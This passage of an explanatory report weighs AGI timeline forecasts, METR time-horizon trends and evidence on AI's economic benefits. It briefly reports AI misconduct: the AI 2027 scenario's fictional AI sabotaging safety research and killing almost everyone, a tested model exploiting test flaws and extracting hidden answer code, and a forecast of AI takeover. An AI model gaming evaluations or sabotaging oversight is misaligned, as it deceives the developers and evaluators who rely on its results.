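# Are AGI Timelines Realistic? The Public Evidence on Forecasts and on AI's Realised Benefits

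## What the forecasts predict and what would count as a benefit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Most readers see forecasts of its arrival, known as timelines, in headlines that give a year, often alongside a promise of faster economic growth or new cures. To judge whether such a headline is realistic, a reader has to know what event the forecaster meant, how probable the forecaster thought it was by that year, and what must happen afterwards before anyone benefits.

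### The milestones

The term AGI alone doesn't make clear what a forecast predicts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. *Broad timelines* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued current AI already qualifies as AGI.

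Some forecasters choose narrower milestones to make their target more precise. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress, has three such milestones, called Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Its developers have largely dropped the word AGI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and proven forecasters, uses its own definition of AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute sets out in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The Expert Survey on Progress in AI uses the terms high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey's 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers.

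| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Limit on cost or computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Coder (AC) | All the coding at a leading AI company, so that the company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code | 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All the company's AI research, so that it would choose the AI over a team of the best human researchers working without AI | 1% of the company's computing power, plus the 5% for coding |
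| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts; as a test, 95% of remote jobs in the US | Half of US computing power for AI, to do any tenth of those jobs at once |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a professional at the 90th percentile | At most five times the cost of human labour |
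| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Every task, unaided, better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Every occupation, unaided, better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |

Much of the difference in difficulty comes from breadth. An AC has to master one kind of work inside one kind of company. A SAR must do that and also have what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, meaning skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. TED-AI extends the standard from AI research to law, finance and other computer work, while HLMI and FAOL also include physical work, which requires robots. In 2023 the surveyed researchers gave at least even odds that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. They thought it would take about 17 years before AI could wire a new house.

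LEAP's AGI is hard to place in this order. Its standard of skill is lower than TED-AI's, since the AI need not match the very best people and may fail at a tenth of the tasks. But the system must be on sale at a bounded price, and the forecast counts as fulfilled only once more than half of the panel agree that AGI exists. A company could therefore be running a TED-AI privately before LEAP's AGI had arrived. HLMI has the strictest price limit. AI that outdoes a good lawyer at twice the lawyer's fee can meet LEAP's definition but not HLMI's. HLMI also covers every task except those where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury, so a single task that AI still can't do can delay it for years.

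High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive at nearly the same time, since occupations consist largely of tasks. Yet the surveyed researchers forecast HLMI for 2047 and FAOL for 2116, about seventy years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and respondents to the FAOL question had first considered occupations such as truck driver and surgeon. Some may also have forecast adoption, although both questions were only about feasibility. When an article cites either year, it helps to check the survey question behind it.

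### One forecast, several years

A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution that divides 100% among the years in which the milestone might arrive and the possibility that it never does. Survey researchers can build one from very few numbers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each set, and averaged the curves. The distribution below is an invented example, dated as if made at the end of 2026.

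| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 12% | 22% |
| 2029 | 13% | 35% |
| 2030 | 9% | 44% |
| 2031 | 6% | 50% |
| 2032–2035 | 16% | 66% |
| 2036–2045 | 16% | 82% |
| 2046–2060 | 8% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2029; some later rows have bigger totals only because they cover many years. The forecaster still gives a 65% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2029. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI has arrived, is the end of 2031. The 10% date is the end of 2027. From this one forecast, a newspaper could truthfully report that AGI may come by the end of 2027, that 2029 is the most likely year, or that AGI has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2031.

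A forecast's median can move later simply because time passes without AGI. Suppose 2029 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The 35% chance given to AGI arriving by then is ruled out, so the remaining 65% now covers every possibility. The new median is the date by which half of that 65%, or 32.5%, has accumulated. In the original forecast, the running total reaches 35% + 32.5% = 67.5% in late 2036, so the median is now five years later even though the forecaster has not changed any of the original judgements.

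Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. Ord describes one for TED-AI that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, held in early 2026. Its most likely year was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, its 10% date was 2027, and its 90% date was after 2050. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" leaves out some of the information in that forecast but is still a better summary than "4 years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

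Journalists have confused the mode with the median. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025, explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year and that his median had already moved to 2028. Some months later, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other papers reported that he had pushed his forecast back. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replied that the papers had compared his old mode with the output of a new model run on a colleague's median settings. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The papers were right that his forecast had moved later, but their comparison could not show by how much.

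### Forecasts that hold only on a condition

In LEAP, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. On the assumption that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 to remove the assumption gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so even odds fall in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because each input is a median over many people's answers, but it is clearly later than 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's own heading for these results omits the condition and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

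The most aggressive current forecast has a different condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The group had been vague about this condition until August, when it conceded in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming none. It now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

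To turn that into a forecast of what will actually happen, a reader has to estimate the chance of a slowdown and the chance that TED-AI arrives in time despite one. For example, if the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the reader puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. Lifland and colleagues are calling for an industry-wide pause. If they get one, their forecast can no longer be tested, because it assumes that nobody slows down.

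### From ability to benefit

All of these milestones concern what AI can do, but people still have to put it to use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it spreads into widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. Computer scientists tend to forecast the capability and economists the effects, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

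Tracing AI's benefits means separating six steps: AI can do a task, people use it for that task, workers save time, firms produce more, the economy grows, and lives improve. Different evidence applies to each step, and a gain at one can shrink or disappear at the next.

Benchmarks and controlled tests show what a system can do but not whether it is used, since a developer may hold it back for legal or strategic reasons and customers may find it too expensive or too hard to fit into their work. Usage records and surveys measure adoption, which can be very fast. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Productivity gains can take much longer. In American manufacturing, sector-wide gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues give both examples but warn against assuming that AI will face the same delays, because it spreads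 as software and might help with its own deployment.

Trials that compare people working with and without AI can show whether workers save time. The usual problem is applying a result for one task to a whole job. The economist Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a developer who writes code twice as fast still waits for code reviews and sits in meetings. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the working week. Doubling its speed lets the developer do the same work in 85% of the time, so output per hour can rise by about 18%. Even if writing code took no time, output per hour could rise by no more than 43%, because the other 70% of the week is unchanged. Both figures assume that the developer fills the freed hours with equally useful work.

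For firms, the best evidence compares the output of those that have adopted AI with that of similar firms that have not. *AI and productivity*, by Allas, cites a study by the research body CEBR which found that AI adoption raised labour productivity at European firms by 4%, with no evidence of fewer jobs. Allas finds no detectable gain in the UK's national figures. The two findings are compatible. If firms that produce a quarter of a country's output each gain 4%, national output rises by 1%. Spread over four years, that adds a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, which is hard to tell from ordinary fluctuation.

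National statistics can also overstate AI's benefits. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it rises when firms cut hours, whatever the reason. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the recent American rise largely to falling hours. If AI were behind the rise, the industries that use it most should show the largest gains, but the paper finds that they do not.

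Economic growth does not always improve people's lives. Output can rise while workers' share of it falls, which the economist Daron Acemoglu considers the most plausible outcome for AI, and many people may then be no better off. The evidence for whether lives have improved is in wages, prices, health and free time. Some benefits also barely affect economic statistics, such as the lives saved by a more accurate cancer test.

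In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) to predict the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Their long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it will exist. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, compared with official and private baselines of about 2%. That would be a large change, but it is far short of the tenfold acceleration that some writers on "transformative AI" have in mind, so a claim that AI will transform the economy can be checked only if it includes a number.

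Projected gains also need to be distinguished from realised ones. A projected gain is an estimate of what AI could add, usually based on the tasks it could do and an assumption about how many firms will adopt it. A realised gain is measured after people have used AI, like the 4% in European firms. Projections vary widely. Karger and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the most exposed countries, which compounds to between 4% and 14%. A Wharton model projects gains of 1.5% by 2035. Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 points a year to growth in total factor productivity (the output that more labour and capital do not explain), or 0.7% over a decade. The highest figure is about twenty times the lowest, though the comparison is loose because the measures differ.

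Some forecasters expect AGI within a few years and large benefits soon after, mainly because they think AI will speed up AI research. Others expect the benefits to take decades, because they think either that AGI is far off or that people and firms will be slow to use even very capable AI.

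## The case that transformative AI arrives within a few years

People who expect AGI within a few years usually argue in two stages. First, AI's measured ability at software and research tasks has grown at a fairly steady rate for years, and a few more years at that rate would bring it level with an AI company's own researchers. Second, AI at that level would speed up the research that improves it, so progress would accelerate. The second stage extends the forecast beyond coding. Trends in coding ability don't show when AI will master law or run a factory, but a company with the equivalent of thousands of extra researchers might soon work out how to train AI for both.

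AI can accelerate its own progress only if it is well suited to doing AI research. That research happens mostly on computers, and a program can often check the results, which makes it easier to train models to do it. AI must also add research effort at least as fast as improvements become harder to find. Forecasters use the term "software-only singularity" for progress that keeps accelerating through software improvements alone, without more chips. Whether this is possible is one of the main points in dispute.

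### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a story in *AI 2027*. They began by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and set out to describe concretely what that would look like.

In the story, AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026, mainly at coding. By early 2026, AI software improves about 1.5 times as fast with their help as it would with people alone. In early 2027, the agents do nearly all the coding at OpenBrain, a fictional leading company, and China steals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of OpenBrain's best model. Each generation of AI then helps build the next. About a year after coding is automated, OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

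The story then has two endings. OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. If it votes not to, robots build more robots from 2028, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. If it votes to slow down, the company gains a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which is enough to avoid that outcome. Co-author Eli Lifland agreed on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that humanity gets luckier in this second ending than it should. Astral Codex Ten gave about 2029 as the date by which AI runs most of the economy, so any large benefits would follow automated coding by roughly two years.

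When work on AI 2027 began, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast. The authors kept that year even after his median moved later. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is roughly a one in five chance that events go at least that fast.

The details were less likely still. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. If an event in the scenario hasn't happened, that is therefore weak evidence about the date. The pace of progress is a better test. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put it at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%.

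### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, produces the best-known of the steady trends. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to get from individual tasks to a trend:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.
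2. The AI gets tools and six attempts at each task. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.
5. Plotting the horizons of many models against their release dates gives the doubling time, which is how long it takes for the horizon to double.

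If H is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the fitted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b), where b sets how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when (t/H)^b equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b). An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if b is 1, and 6 hours if b is 2.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its even odds of success are an average across tasks of about that length, and the odds on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

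METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and estimated that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, down from 165 days on the old suite. The doubling time over the whole series, which starts with models from 2019, stayed near 196 days. The horizon grows about sevenfold a year at the 131-day rate and less than fourfold at the 196-day rate.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a forecaster who follows this trend closely and now works at METR, described underestimating it. In mid-January the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low.

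Extrapolating the trend shows why people find this persuasive. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. Counting from February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, AI would reach year-long software projects in autumn 2028 at the faster doubling time and in early 2030 at the slower one. Neither date assumes further speed-up from AI doing research.

Later readings are less certain. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR in November, uses new tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of these are far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities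 are still growing exponentially.

### Objections to the trend

The recent figures are noisy because there are so few long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to about 16 months of progress at the faster doubling time. The recent figures are also more sensitive to choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of earlier models fell by less. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests so often that its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. In one case, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

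The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger professionals did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

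A doubling of the time horizon may also reflect a different gain in ability depending on the horizon's length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range, their horizons would have grown fast with only a modest gain in ability. Outside that range, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same amount of difficulty, so recent doublings are easier to compare with one another.

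The objection most relevant to AGI is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people, shared history and results that are hard to score. METR warns that its two-hour tasks are best thought of as taking a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and reports that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole.

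OpenAI has published some figures on less tidy work. For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, the company estimated how often coding agents finish its own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
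| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used in-house data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly mislead forecasters. Naam estimated METR's 80% horizon for September's best models by converting their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

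Much of this gap comes from using the 80% reading. Fitting METR's formula to the rates in the table, with each band's midpoint on a log scale as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's own trend. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The fit is rough because it uses only two points, and the 80% figures lie well below either band. Still, the results suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks but fail too many short ones to work unsupervised. Researchers who check the agents' work can gain a lot from them, but a company can't yet rely on them to replace its researchers.

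Naam notes some objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would especially affect the 80% reading, because if more than a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible, no AI could reach 80% at any task length.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a much smaller gap for ordinary work. It puts the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of the horizon on METR's suite, with no sign that the gap is growing fast. For large software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it puts the 50% horizon at about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. The suite may therefore understate AI's ability at some AI research work and overstate it at the rest.

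Judgement is the models' clearest weakness. METR's November update tested models on designing new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At the research organisation Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest current models, was a substantial step up on tasks that a program can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Choosing which experiments to run takes judgement, so an SAR would need to close this gap, while an AC might not.

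The pace could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and reinforces what works. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget, but they won't be able to once it is a large part. The post forecasts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, though its median estimate is still about three years to AGI.

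### How the forecasters' dates moved

Forecasters can't turn even a perfectly measured trend into a date without also estimating the time horizon AI needs to replace a company's engineers. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to write *AI 2027*, has had trouble with this estimate. Its forecasts moved later when it published a new model in December 2025, then earlier three times in 2026.

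| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR, a harder milestone | In 2027 | In 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives the reasons for the April change. METR's new suite showed faster growth, and new models kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

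That last change came from a judgement about what the trend means, not from the trend itself. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings (log2(3)). At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about six months, about a third of the roughly 18 months by which Kokotajlo's median moved.

By August the group was unsure which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagreed about how much the trend should speed up as AI improves, which can change the forecast date a lot. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

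The simple version of the uplift method needs three numbers: today's uplift, the uplift at which AI counts as an AC, and a doubling time. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1x means no gain at all. The time to reach an AC is:

months = doubling time × log2((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2x, a target uplift of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus one, has to grow from 1 to 19, and that takes about 4.25 doublings (log2(19)). At five months each, they take about 21 months, so an AC arrives in May 2028. Each row of the table changes one input, except the last, which changes two.

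| Current uplift | Target uplift | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival of AC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.6 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 3.6 months | 6.57 | 24 | August 2028 |

The target hardly matters, since raising it from 20x to 32x, the median value in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect because it scales the whole answer, so each extra month of doubling time adds more than four months to the wait. The current uplift moves the date most in this table because people disagree about it so much, even though it enters only through a logarithm. Lowering it from 2x to 1.2x cuts the gain from 100% to 20%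 and delays an AC by a year. Kokotajlo thought of 1.04x, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as something like a lower bound. Starting there would move the date to spring 2030.

The five-month doubling time is also uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic staff implied about 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo chose five, partly out of deference to other researchers who thought growth was slower. Either figure has to hold for at least four more doublings. The surveys cover between three and four doublings, and they reflect the opinions of one company's own employees.

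All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, since his own guesses went into each method. His colleagues used the same methods and ended up much less sure. Lifland's 80% range for an AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later the group changed its dates again, this time mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making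 progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%.

Speeding up progress by 1.7x requires raising staff productivity by much more than 1.7x, because research also uses computing power, and engineers don't get more of it by writing code faster. At 1.7x, a year of progress at the old pace takes about seven months.

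The group then estimated when an SAR would arrive in several ways, including a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson.

| Method | Arrival of SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
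| Extend the growing uplift that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date because it accounts for research speeding up further as AI takes over more of it. That date moves later if the group also requires the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026. The group bases its forecasts of an SAR in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 on these results. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown.

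The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use recent data from Anthropic and the last one depends directly on METR's estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by a true overall figure anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. If an AI share of 80% applies to the exponent, an overall figure of 2x implies about 1.7x from AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). By the same calculation, 1.3x implies about 1.2x, which is no more than the figure for May and would remove most of the reason for the revision. An overall figure of 3x implies about 2.4x, in which case even the new dates might be too late. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they had not settled why their earlier model had been so far off.

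The TED-AI forecast also requires a jump that none of these trends measures. It gives even odds of TED-AI before 2028. If an SAR arrives during 2027, AI would have only months to go from doing the best AI research to doing expert work in nearly every field by that date. The forecasters expect this because an SAR would be improving AI very quickly. Someone who thinks that a lack of computing power for experiments, or of data from other professions, would slow that progress could accept their date for an SAR and still expect TED-AI years later.

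Others who follow AI closely also shortened their forecasts in November, though not always by as much. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

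OpenAI's target is a little later than the AI Futures Project's date for an SAR, and less demanding. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

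## The case that large benefits will take decades

People who expect AI's large benefits to take decades make two arguments. One is that current methods lack something AGI needs, so AGI itself is far off. The other is that although AI is improving fast, firms, regulators and whole industries will need decades to make good use of it. A breakthrough at an AI company could refute the first argument without refuting the second.

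### What current methods may lack

The two sides disagree less about AGI itself than they appear to. In November, Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median forecast for full automation is 2040. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher figure, but even a 10% chance means he doesn't regard current methods as a dead end.

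Other sceptics name particular abilities that AI lacks, starting with reliability. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving software, measured progress in "nines" in an October 2025 interview, *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes as much work as the last. Tesla's software gained two or three nines during his five years there. Long tasks need many nines because errors accumulate. If each step of a 100-step task works 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

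METR's trend suggests that each extra nine of reliability could come sooner than Karpathy expects. If an AI is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, its time horizon doubles whenever its failure rate halves. Another nine means cutting the failure rate tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings (log2(10)), or about 14 months at METR's 131-day rate. But this assumption implies that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, and in OpenAI's in-house results, its agents' 50% horizon more than doubled while their 80% horizon barely rose.

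Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reported a similar gap in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. His team tested whether agents give the same result each time, cope with small changes, detect their own failures, and avoid irreversible damage. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Benchmarks can hide this gap because an agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks gets the same score as one that fails at random 30% of the time. A firm can rely on the first agent by giving it only the tasks it always completes, but somebody has to check everything the second one does.

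Narayanan also thinks AI lacks creativity, especially the kind that connects fields nobody had thought to connect. Drawing on the AI researcher François Chollet, he suggests that people may think more flexibly than models because they build complex ideas out of a few simple ones. He presents this as a guess that still needs testing.

Results in mathematics have since weakened the broad version of this claim, and it is no longer plausible that current methods can't produce important new mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". At that point, Anthropic had published only an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then one of the most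 famous open problems in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis followed in November.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said after the company announced its August results that its Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics. A program can check a proof but not whether a question was worth asking, and Narayanan expects AI to lag wherever results are hard to check.

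To test this in AI research, Narayanan's team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers have studied for months but not yet published. Those researchers then judge the agents' work. *At a glance*, an index of essays by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, lists an August essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", based on two case studies. Two cases prove little alone, but METR's staff reached a similar conclusion in November about the evaluations that models had designed.

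Learning on the job may be the hardest gap to close. A person who struggles with a problem for a week comes to understand it differently and retains that understanding. Today's models don't improve in this way while they work, and Narayanan found that most research on continual learning aims to prevent forgetting rather than deepen understanding. The mathematical results don't show that models can learn this way, since a model can prove a theorem without getting better at mathematics.

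Kokotajlo told Patel that limits such as AI's need for huge amounts of data "will melt away relatively quickly" once AI automates AI research. This reply works only if AI can automate research while it still has those limits. If research requires abilities that AI lacks, people will have to give AI those abilities first.

The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that sceptics must explain why AI couldn't learn any given human task, and that nobody has. theahura reasons that a company can pay people to record themselves doing the task and train the next model on the recordings. That should work well for jobs that many people do in similar ways, but less well for choosing research questions, where good examples are rare and it can take years to find out which choices were good. Physical work is closer to the first case, and even Erdil expects AI to be able to control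 robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year.

### Four stages at different speeds

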